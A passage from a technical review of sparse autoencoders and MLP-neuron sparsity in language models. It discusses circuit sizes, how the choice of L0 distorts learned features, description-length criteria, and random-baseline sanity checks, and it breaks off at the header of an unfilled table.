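If the guarantee holds, sentiment in this SAE depends on far more than a handful of latents. But the guarantee requires knockoffs drawn from the true distribution of the latents, and Enkhbayar used a Gaussian approximation. SAE latents are never negative and often exactly zero. One of the strongest latents selected was active on only 5% of the inputs, and a Gaussian copy of it would have a very different distribution. The actual false discovery rate could therefore be above 10%. Knockoffs are also random, and the study reports only one draw, so another draw could select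 a somewhat different set of latents.

A latent can fail the test because its signal is too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences or because other latents carry the same information, so the test does not justify Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the tested latents represent noise or spurious correlations. The 25% figure is also not an estimate of the share for the whole dictionary, since he left out more than 32,000 less active latents. The reported accuracy of 77.4% is for the training sentences, so the study does not show how well the selected latents predict sentiment in new text.

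### Finding concepts nobody specified

*Position* defends SAEs on different grounds. It argues that the negative results come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept, such as detecting harmful intent or making a model discuss a given subject. For these tasks, a researcher can collect labelled examples and train a detector directly. SAEs are more useful when the researcher does not know which concept to look for.

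One of its examples is a study of which news headlines attract readers. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. They used the descriptions as hypotheses, such as that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. This approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful.

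Reliability matters less when latents are used to discover hypotheses than when they are used to detect concepts. A latent that misses half the relevant headlines would make a poor detector, but it can still lead researchers to a correct hypothesis. They can then label the texts for the concept directly and check whether it predicts engagement.

*Position* also argues that SAEs do worse at detection because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This explains why SAEs cannot beat the best possible classifier on the original activations, but not why they failed to help when data were scarce. A representation with less information can still make a label easier to learn from a few examples.

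Ordinary probes can also make the kind of discovery credited to SAEs. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it, too, responded most strongly to punctuation.

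Sparse features can also help researchers discover useful concepts when the model's underlying representation is dense, just as the lasso can select a short list of useful predictors when many variables matter. Confirming that a concept predicts clicks provides evidence about headlines and readers, but doesn't show whether the language model represents that concept as a separate feature.

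## Sparsity in neurons, a basis the fit did not choose

MLP neurons allow researchers to look for sparsity in a language model without training an SAE. In most current models, the MLP in each layer computes

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

m = W_down h

Here x is the block's input from the residual stream, SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of h is the activation of one neuron, and m is the output that the block adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron therefore adds its activation times a fixed vector, its column of W_down.

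The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, and this fixes the axes. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). So rotating the neurons changes what the network computes. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. Rotating every vector in it and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it would give a model with exactly the same predictions.

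Researchers call a basis privileged when the architecture singles out its axes in this way. Training can still favour some axes of the residual stream. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that independently trained models show similar tuning along individual residual coordinates, and suggests that these coordinates may inherit their tuning from a few MLP neurons. It also notes that a privileged axis need not represent a single concept.

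Neurons are the closest counterpart to the economists' untransformed predictors. Their weights are learned, but to predict text, usually with no reward for sparsity. Any sparsity in neurons could still come from the text or the architecture.

### How to measure a circuit

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for a particular task. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. For example, Llama 3.1 8B should score "are" above "is" after "The parents". They used four sentence templates, with 300 sentence pairs per template to choose neurons and 40 other pairs to test the choice.

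A circuit here is a set of neurons, and the same neuron at two different tokens counts twice. To test a circuit, the researchers fixed every MLP neuron outside it at its average activation, left the rest of the model running, and recorded the gap between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms. They then calculated

faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with no neurons) / (gap in full model − gap with no neurons)

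where "no neurons" means that all of them stay at their averages. Completeness is the same fraction when the circuit is fixed and all the other neurons work normally. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the gap is 4 in the full model and 0.5 with no neurons. A circuit that produces a gap of 3.65 has a faithfulness of 0.9, and if the gap falls to 0.85 without it, its completeness is 0.1.

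Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at every token, far too many to test every possible set. Arora and colleagues gave each neuron an attribution score, an estimate of its effect on the gap, and kept the k neurons with the highest scores. They compared two ways of calculating the score. One, integrated gradients, multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between the two sentences of a pair by the gap's average sensitivity to that activation. Estimating this average took ten backward passes through the model.

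RelP needs only one. It fixes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the SiLU's multiplier at their values on the given sentence. The only nonlinearity left is the product of W_gate x and W_up x. Doubling x then quadruples a neuron's activation, so an ordinary gradient calculation counts each contribution twice. RelP corrects for this by halving the gradient at that point. The researchers test the circuit in the original model, so these simplifications affect only which neurons they pick.

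### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and Arora and colleagues report that roughly 100 were needed to control the model's behaviour. Circuits made of SAE latents were about the same size. The SAEs came from an existing collection trained on the same model and had eight times as many latents as the activations have coordinates.

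Whether neurons match SAEs depends on the scoring method. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger than the SAE circuits, and RelP helped the neurons more than it helped the latents. With a method better suited to latents, the SAE circuits could again be smaller. But the comparison favoured the SAEs in one respect, because an SAE circuit could include the reconstruction error, which contains everything the dictionary missed, as its own node. Neurons were also competitive with SAEs in two Gemma 2 models, and in Llama the neuron circuits stayed small when the researchers scored neurons without paired sentences.

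Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the MLP output m as the neuron baseline instead of the activations h. Circuits of output coordinates were about 100 times larger, even though each layer has fewer output coordinates (4,096) than neurons (14,336). If a single neuron is active, h has one non-zero entry, but W_down spreads that neuron's effect over practically all the coordinates of m, so a circuit would have to keep thousands of them to preserve the effect.

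Selection alone can't explain the small neuron circuits. Picking the k highest scores always returns k items, just as TopK always returns k latents, but the same procedure applied to the same computation in other coordinates needed circuits 100 times larger to reach the same faithfulness.

Agreement is an easy case, however. The test compares two forms of one verb, and a neuron fixed at its average still carries whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next, so the circuit needs to convey little more than whether the subject is singular or plural. The full model also scores exactly 1 by definition, so this test, unlike a forecasting contest, cannot count against using every neuron.

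The connections between neurons were less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections, roughly 100 per neuron, to get faithfulness above 80%.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model could answer this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. They kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the combined scores of the five most likely next tokens, which left 257 neurons. From these they hand-picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

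They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant, which changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups in ways that fitted the labels. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, led the model to name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons matter. The count of 257 is weaker evidence of sparsity, because it depends on the threshold. RelP conserves the total score from layer to layer, so if every score in a layer is positive, at most 200 of that layer's neurons can reach 0.5%. If 1,000 neurons each contributed 0.1%, they would account for the whole output, but none would reach the threshold. The lasso discarded dense signals in the economists' simulations for the same reason. The agreement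 result is stronger evidence of sparsity because the researchers checked what happened when they fixed all the other neurons.

They also removed by hand 12 neurons from the circuits, which appeared in every dataset and at many token positions and seemed to carry no task-specific information. Removing them makes a circuit easier to read, but it also excludes the densest neurons from the count.

The size of a circuit depends on how a particular model learned the task, as well as on the task itself. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares an ordinary model with one in which each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. The two models predicted text equally well in pretraining, but the second model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

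### One job per neuron

A circuit with few neurons is useful to people only if they can understand the neurons. The usual example of one that is hard to understand is the neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model that responded to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons in modern models are mostly understandable.

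Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In the one-layer model, by contrast, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

The estimate depends on what counts as one job. During training, one of Cammarata's example neurons first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself" as well. Cammarata sees a single concept growing in a reasonable direction, but another rater might count two. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figure changes with the threshold, especially with how many weak activations the rater considers. Scoring the poles separately also raises the figure, since a neuron with a different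 job at each pole counts as two successes.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), also by Shone and Dunlap, judges neurons by what they contribute to the model's output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was active on two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In both cases, the neuron made the token "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap interpreted the neurons' output vectors with a tool called the J-lens, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

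This standard is more lenient than the one the Korean-and-HTTP neuron failed. A neuron that is active on unrelated texts passes if it has the same effect on each. The 1% figure covers only concepts contributed at the same time.

The same study shows that interpretable neurons are not necessarily sparse. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow the mechanism even though the fact was not stored in a small number of neurons.

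Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested written descriptions of neurons by giving a judge model a description and asking whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy contrast. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really do have several unrelated meanings. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the study had used and proposed harder ones, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

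Transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to imitate an MLP instead of rebuilding an activation, provide independent support for the neuron basis. The architecture fixes that basis, but a transcoder's latents can take any direction. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders and found that in late layers, over half of the latent activity came from latents that closely matched a single neuron in both input and output directions. These latents also reappeared more consistently across training runs than the others did.

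### Few neurons per task, many per token

A neuron can be irrelevant to subject-verb agreement and still be active on every token, so small circuits do not show that few neurons are active at a time. Tigges and colleagues measured neuron sparsity directly in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. The model's loss, which measures its error in predicting the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

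But Tigges and colleagues did not alter the model's shared expert, which processes every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert was included. The study also measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The table gives the results for the four families of ordinary, dense models.

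| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the number needed rose in every family, so larger models are sparser only if sparsity is measured by share.

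In the largest Gemma 3 model, 286,000 neurons over 62 layers is about 4,600 per layer, nearly as many as the 5,376 dimensions of the residual stream. SAEs with an L0 of 80 or 160 have roughly 30 to 60 times fewer active latents. The comparison is loose because this test removed neurons from all layers at once, while researchers usually insert an SAE at one layer.

Models about the size of Llama 3.1 8B need over 100,000 neurons per token to preserve their predictions in general, but Llama needs only about 200 for subject-verb agreement. These results are compatible because choosing between "is" and "are" is one small part of predicting text, and other parts can depend on other neurons.

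The researchers chose how much extra loss to accept, and that determined the neuron counts in the table, whereas the L0 of a TopK autoencoder is fixed in advance. These counts may be too high, because the strongest activations do not always have the largest effects, and a better way of choosing neurons might need fewer.

The architecture could also produce much of the concentration. If W_gate x and W_up x were independent Gaussian noise, with ReLU in place of SiLU, half of the neurons would be exactly zero and the strongest 7.8% would hold about 79% of the total squared activation, compared with 38% for plain Gaussian values. These shares do not translate directly into loss, but they show that a few neurons can hold most of the squared activation even when a model has learned nothing. Arora and colleagues likewise suggest that such gated MLPs may favour sparsity. Mixture-of-experts models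 enforce it by sending each token to only some of the experts.

Routing can make neurons look more selective too. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons' strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens when it looked only at the tokens sent to that expert. The neurons looked almost as selective when it grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of by expert. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model that Goodfire used.

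### From neurons to the residual stream

If few neurons are active in an MLP, its output has a sparse description, with the columns of W_down as the dictionary. This does not guarantee a sparse description of the residual stream, which sums the outputs of every earlier MLP and attention layer. With 4,600 active neurons per layer, two layers of the largest Gemma 3 model add over 9,000 terms to a vector of 5,376 numbers. In general, that vector alone is not enough to work out how active each neuron was.

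Even if a model's neurons are sparse, its residual stream could have a shorter description in a different dictionary, since many neurons can contribute to the same feature. The residual stream could also have a sparse code in a model whose neurons are dense. Evidence about neurons therefore can't replace evidence about the residual stream, where many SAEs operate.

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) predicts that in models close to full capacity, the residual stream uses something like superposition but the MLP neurons do not. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more. Linsefors also cites a method for dividing MLP weights into separate components, which found fewer working components than there are neurons. Nobody has yet confirmed the prediction by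 measuring both the residual stream and the MLP neurons in the same model. If it is correct, researchers may not need learned dictionaries for MLP neurons, but the original reason for training SAEs on the residual stream still holds.

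## How the number of active latents changes what is learned

Anyone who trains an SAE on the residual stream has to choose L0, either directly, as with TopK, or through the weight of a penalty. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that this choice affects the directions in the dictionary as well as the level of detail. With a low L0, the latents may no longer match the features that produced the data.

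### Two features and one active latent

Suppose A and B are perpendicular features, each with a strength of 1 when present. Out of 100 tokens, 60 have both features, 10 have only A, 10 have only B and 20 have neither. The SAE has two latents but can use only one on each token.

In the true dictionary, one latent points along A and the other along B. It exactly rebuilds the tokens that have only one feature. On each of the 60 tokens with both, it rebuilds one feature and misses the other, which gives a squared error of 1, so the average over all 100 tokens is 0.60.

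If the A latent instead points halfway between A and B, it lies exactly along their sum, so the SAE rebuilds the 60 tokens with both perfectly. On the 10 tokens with only A, it returns half of A and adds half of B, for an error of 0.5. The other latent still rebuilds B exactly. The average error is now 0.05, a twelfth of the true dictionary's. The best direction for the A latent is about 43 degrees from A, slightly short of halfway.

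Training moves towards this direction because even a slight turn lowers the average error. Turning the A latent by a small amount ε towards B lowers the error by about 2ε on each token with both features and raises it by about ε² on each token with A alone. When ε is 0.1, the average error falls from 0.60 to 0.48. *Sparse but Wrong* proves more generally that, for any number of perpendicular features, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more active features than the SAE can use. Training therefore moves away from the true dictionary even when it starts there.

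### Synthetic data with a known L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs on synthetic data made from five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. They also trained one with an L0 of 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it fixes only the average number of active latents per input. Its latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature, even though training started from the correct dictionary. When the correlation was −0.4, they took on a negative amount of it. Similarly, an SAE trained on a language model might learn a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature, because the two rarely occur together.

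The proof does not fully explain these results. Like the two-feature example, it leaves out the SAE's offset vectors. Without offsets, mixing helps whenever two features sometimes occur together, and the mixing is always positive. In the experiments, however, the sign of the mixing matched the sign of the correlation, and uncorrelated features did not mix. This is probably because an offset can supply the average amount of a missing feature. Mixing then helps only if a latent predicts departures from that average, which requires a correlation.

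A larger dataset had 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, also limited to five active latents, had an error of 4.88. The trained SAE also had the lower error at other L0s below 11.

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. This can favor the wrong design, because when L0 is too low, a training method that found the true features would have higher error than one that mixed them. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) therefore treats the mixing of features as a third quantity, alongside the number of active latents and the error.

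Correcting an L0 that was too low late in training did not fully repair the dictionary. When the researchers raised L0 gradually from 2 to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end, but when they lowered it from 20 to 11, the SAE learned the correct features.

### Fixing q at a low value

A regression limited to too few predictors has a related problem. Suppose two predictors on the same scale have a correlation of 0.8 and a coefficient of 1 each. A model that can include only one of them gives it a coefficient of 1.8, because it also captures part of the other's effect. Economists call this omitted-variable bias, and fixing the inclusion probability q at a low value makes it more likely. The included predictor is still an identifiable economic series, even though its coefficient is wrong. In an SAE with too low an L0, the latent's direction changes as well, so a researcher who interprets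 the latent as a single feature may be describing a mixture of features.

Giannone and colleagues could also judge what they lost by using a strict prior, since they had an estimate of q to compare it with. An SAE's reconstruction error rises as L0 falls, but researchers usually treat this as a normal consequence of a sparser code.

### Too many active latents

An L0 above the true value also causes mixing. On the 50-feature data, the SAE with an L0 of 18 mixed some features but still learned many correct latents, whereas at an L0 of 5 the mixing affected every latent.

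The two-feature example suggests why. If both latents can be active on every token, any pair of directions whose positive combinations can produce both A and B will rebuild all 100 tokens exactly. The true pair is one of many such pairs, so reconstruction error doesn't favor it over the others. But the error doesn't push training away from it either, which may be why starting with a high L0 and lowering it worked.

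### An indicator for L0

Since mixing gives latents shared components, it should make their directions more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose measuring the average similarity between directions:

c = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of latents i and j

The cosine is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. In the two-feature example, c is 0 for the true dictionary and about 0.68 for the one with the lowest error. To use the indicator, a researcher trains SAEs at a range of L0s and looks for the lowest c.

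On the 50-feature data, the lowest point was at an L0 of 11. It stayed near 11 when the researchers squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which made the features overlap. With 25 latents for the 50 features, the lowest point moved to about 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features. A suitable L0 therefore depends on the size of the dictionary as well as the data.

The researchers also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise c. This worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on real language models.

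### Gemma and Llama

The researchers trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on real activations from two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In Llama, c had a clear minimum, but in layer 5 of Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0s. In both models, c rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probes did best at about that L0. The probing tasks came from the benchmark that Kantamneni and colleagues used to compare SAEs with raw activations.

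The agreement with probing is the best evidence for the indicator, because the probes use labels that the SAEs were not trained on. This evidence is still indirect, since a good input for a classifier is not necessarily a feature of the language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the indicator better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the exact optimal L0.

The best L0 may differ between latents. In layer 12 of Gemma, raising L0 from 200 to 750 seemed to make some latents cleaner and others more mixed. JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK at high L0s, and their c was lowest at an L0 of about 250 to 300. The best L0 may also change within a text. According to *Priors in Time*, the code loses local structure wherever activations become denser than the chosen L0 allows.

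Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. They surveyed the open SAEs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, and found that most had an L0 below 100, even though the survey included large language models. The conclusion is well supported for the layers they tested, but less certain for the other SAEs in the survey, which include different models and dictionary sizes, because their experiments show that a suitable L0 depends on dictionary size.

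Even an L0 of 200 is sparse by most standards, at 0.6% of the dictionary and about a tenth of the number of coordinates in either model's activations. So the finding is evidence against very sparse codes, but it does not show that the activations are dense.

### What the indicator would return on dense data

The indicator assumes that a suitable sparsity level exists. Any curve over a range of L0s has a lowest point, so the method would return an L0 even if none were suitable. It compares SAEs only with one another. The proof behind it also assumes that the true features are perpendicular.

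A low c is not evidence of real features, since random directions in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions would have an average similarity of only about 0.017. Perpendicular directions can also give a poor sparse code. In the simplified model from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, activations vary along many perpendicular directions at once. A dictionary of these directions has a c of exactly zero at every L0, even when L0 is so low that the code discards almost all of the variation.

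That dictionary is fixed, and a trained one could behave differently. *Sparse but Wrong* used synthetic datasets in which 22% or 40% of the features were active on average, so it does not show what happens when nearly all features are active at once. If activations were Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction, there would be no true dictionary, and the lowest point would probably reflect the training method.

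In JumpReLU autoencoders trained on the synthetic data, L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of penalty weights. This may be a better sign of a real level, because L0 would more likely change steadily with the penalty if the data had no natural level. Researchers could test this on simulated dense data, just as the economists tested their method on data in which all 100 predictors were active.

### Choosing L0 by description length

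A different approach is to choose the SAE that describes the activations in the fewest bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give an approximate upper bound on the bits per token:

bits = L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Here D is the dictionary size, log₂ D is the number of bits needed to identify one active latent, and B is the number of bits needed to encode its value. Lowering L0 usually requires a larger dictionary to keep the same error, so the total number of bits can be lowest at an intermediate L0.

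For an SAE on GPT-2 with an L0 of 65, about 25,000 latents and 7 bits per value, the formula gives 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 coordinates at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The other extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they appear to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, so the SAE's advantage over this useless dictionary is much smaller than they report.

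This method at least compares dense descriptions with sparse ones, but the comparison was uneven because the SAE reproduced only 93% of the variance, while the 768 coordinates reproduce all of it. With 1,405 bits, one could send 200 principal components at 7 bits each. If those also explained 93% of the variance, the dense description would be about as short as the sparse one.

Choosing a dictionary by description length can also avoid some of the false features that a low L0 encourages. In the two-feature example, an SAE with three latents could rebuild all 100 tokens exactly by using one latent for A alone, one for B alone and one for A and B together. Its L0 would be 0.8, against 1.4 for the true dictionary with no limit on active latents. But coding each latent separately as on or off takes 1.91 bits per token with the three latents and 1.76 with the true two, so the true dictionary has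 the shorter description.

This depends on how often the features occur together. If 78 tokens had both features, one had only A and one had only B, the three latents would need 0.92 bits and the two true latents would need 1.48. Using a merged latent would then give a shorter description even if the language model represented A and B separately. Description length therefore measures how efficiently a dictionary describes activations on a particular body of text, and the most efficient dictionary may not match how the model represents the features.

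Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the method only on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with equal error, the one with the shortest description learned features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser SAEs learned nearly whole digits, and denser ones learned small fragments. *Sparse but Wrong* objects that the method is impractical for choosing L0 at a given dictionary size, because it requires equal error and changing L0 changes the error.

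*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies description length to vision models, where each feature can be a block of several dimensions. It uses description length to choose the block size but not L0, and finds that blocks of about three dimensions work best.

### Inferring the number of active latents

Bayesian methods could in principle estimate the sparsity level from the data, as the economists did, but several recent ones do not. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* derives a prior much like the economists' spike-and-slab prior. Finding the most probable code under this prior would require searching through combinations of latents, so the practical method replaces the prior with a fixed number of active latents. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines a probabilistic encoder with TopK, which also fixes the number. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning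 with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) infers which dictionary items are needed to represent the data, but not how many are active on each input.

Zeros can also arise without a sparsity penalty. In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, Oursland (2026) trained an encoder with a loss that favors units that vary and are uncorrelated. On average, 27% of its 64 units were non-zero, compared with 50% in an SAE with an L1 penalty. But Oursland interprets each output as a distance, so zero means a close match with the input, not an inactive latent as in an ordinary SAE. The experiments used only MNIST, and Oursland lists language model activations as untested.

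*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest counterpart to estimating q. Its method, VAEase, modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which the encoder gives each latent a mean and a standard deviation σ and then draws its value at random. The loss penalises any departure from a standard Gaussian, which has a mean of 0 and a σ of 1. A latent that isn't needed for reconstruction can become pure noise and incur no penalty, while a useful one has a σ close to zero. VAEase multiplies each latent's value by 1 − σ, which brings the unneeded ones close to zero, separately for each input. The method doesn't require a preset sparsity weight or number of active latents.

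Lu and colleagues tested it on synthetic data with a known number of dimensions, and on activations from a Pythia model.

| Method | Estimates for three flat subspaces (truth: 4, 4, 4) | Estimates for four curved surfaces (truth: 5, 5, 10, 10) | Average active on Pythia | Error on Pythia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE with L1 | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 | 38.2 | 46.2 |
| SAE with TopK | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 | 30.0 (set in advance) | 45.1 |
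| Ordinary VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 | 87.9 | 48.0 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 | 22.5 | 39.5 |

TopK overestimated the flat subspaces even with k set to the correct value of 4, because it used different latents for different points in the same subspace.

The synthetic results are impressive, but all of that data had the low-dimensional structure that the method's main theorem assumes. A test on dense data would be informative because VAEase could use most of its latents for an input, which TopK with a small k cannot do. For Pythia, the evidence is that VAEase reached a lower error with fewer active latents, but *Sparse but Wrong* shows that a dictionary of mixed features can also do better on that comparison. Lu and colleagues did not examine what the latents meant, so 22.5 is an estimate of how few dimensions can describe the activations, and the language model could use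 a different number of features.

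## Random dictionaries and untrained networks as comparisons

The methods for choosing L0 compare trained dictionaries only with one another, so they cannot show how well an SAE would score if there were no real structure to find. Fava and Lopes used their random predictors to make this kind of comparison on the economic datasets, and two groups have since run similar tests on SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues fill parts of the SAE with random numbers and leave the language model unchanged. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues train ordinary SAEs on language models whose weights are random.

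### 3,200 known features

Korznikov and colleagues began with synthetic data, where they could compare the learned dictionary with the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. The nearest of 3,200 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about a third by chance.

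They trained four designs, called TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Matryoshka nests smaller dictionaries inside the full one and trains each to reconstruct the data by itself. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features but still explained about 67% of the variance.

In a second version, the most common features appeared in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%.

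Recovering only 7 to 9% of the features is less bad than it sounds, because nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The most common 8% account for about 55% of all feature occurrences in these data, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%, so an SAE that finds the common features has found much of what there is to reconstruct. This reasoning doesn't apply to the test where all features were equally frequent, in which three designs explained two-thirds of the variance with directions that were almost all wrong.

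The synthetic problem may be harder than the real one in one respect, because its data had no coordinates to spare. By the K log(N/K) rule for recovering active features, 20 features out of 3,200 need about 100 coordinates, which is all the synthetic data had. On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used 160 latents out of 73,728. The same rule gives about 980 coordinates for that setting, and the model's activations have 2,304. But the synthetic features were independent of one another, and the researchers expect realistic correlations to make recovery harder. On SynthSAEBench, which includes correlations, the designs ranked in a similar order. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between true and learned features was 0.64 for TopK. It was 0.32 for BatchTopK, against roughly 0.13 for random directions, even though BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance.

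Some of the failure comes from how SAEs learn, since slower methods can do better on the same kind of problem. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used an older technique that alternates between searching for the best latent values and updating the dictionary. On small synthetic problems, this raised a random dictionary's recovery score from 0.30 to 0.94 in about 50 rounds. It needed five rounds when it started from a TopK SAE's dictionary, which scored 0.87. The technique does not yet scale to large dictionaries.

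However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a better search within each activation was not enough for encoders to learn the features. The encoders they tested used matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to fit what the previous ones left over, and lowered the reconstruction error by exploiting interference between features.

### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Real activations come with no list of true features. For these, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

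- a frozen decoder, in which the dictionary directions stay random and training adjusts everything else
- a frozen encoder, in which each latent responds to a fixed random direction, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder
- a soft-frozen decoder, in which the directions start random and may turn, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with where they started

The soft-frozen version was inspired by the training of an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder. After 5% of training, the autoencoder already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions had barely moved.

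The researchers used two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, and scored every version in four ways. Explained variance measures how well a version reconstructs the activations. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described a latent from the passages that activated it most, and a second copy used the description to predict which of 100 other passages activated it. Half of them did, so random guessing scores 0.5. Sparse probing measures how well one or five latents can classify texts, and random guessing again scores 0.5.

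The last measure, causal editing, tests whether editing latents can change one fact without changing others. The researchers copied some latent values from "Tokyo" into "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

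The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160.

| Site and measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
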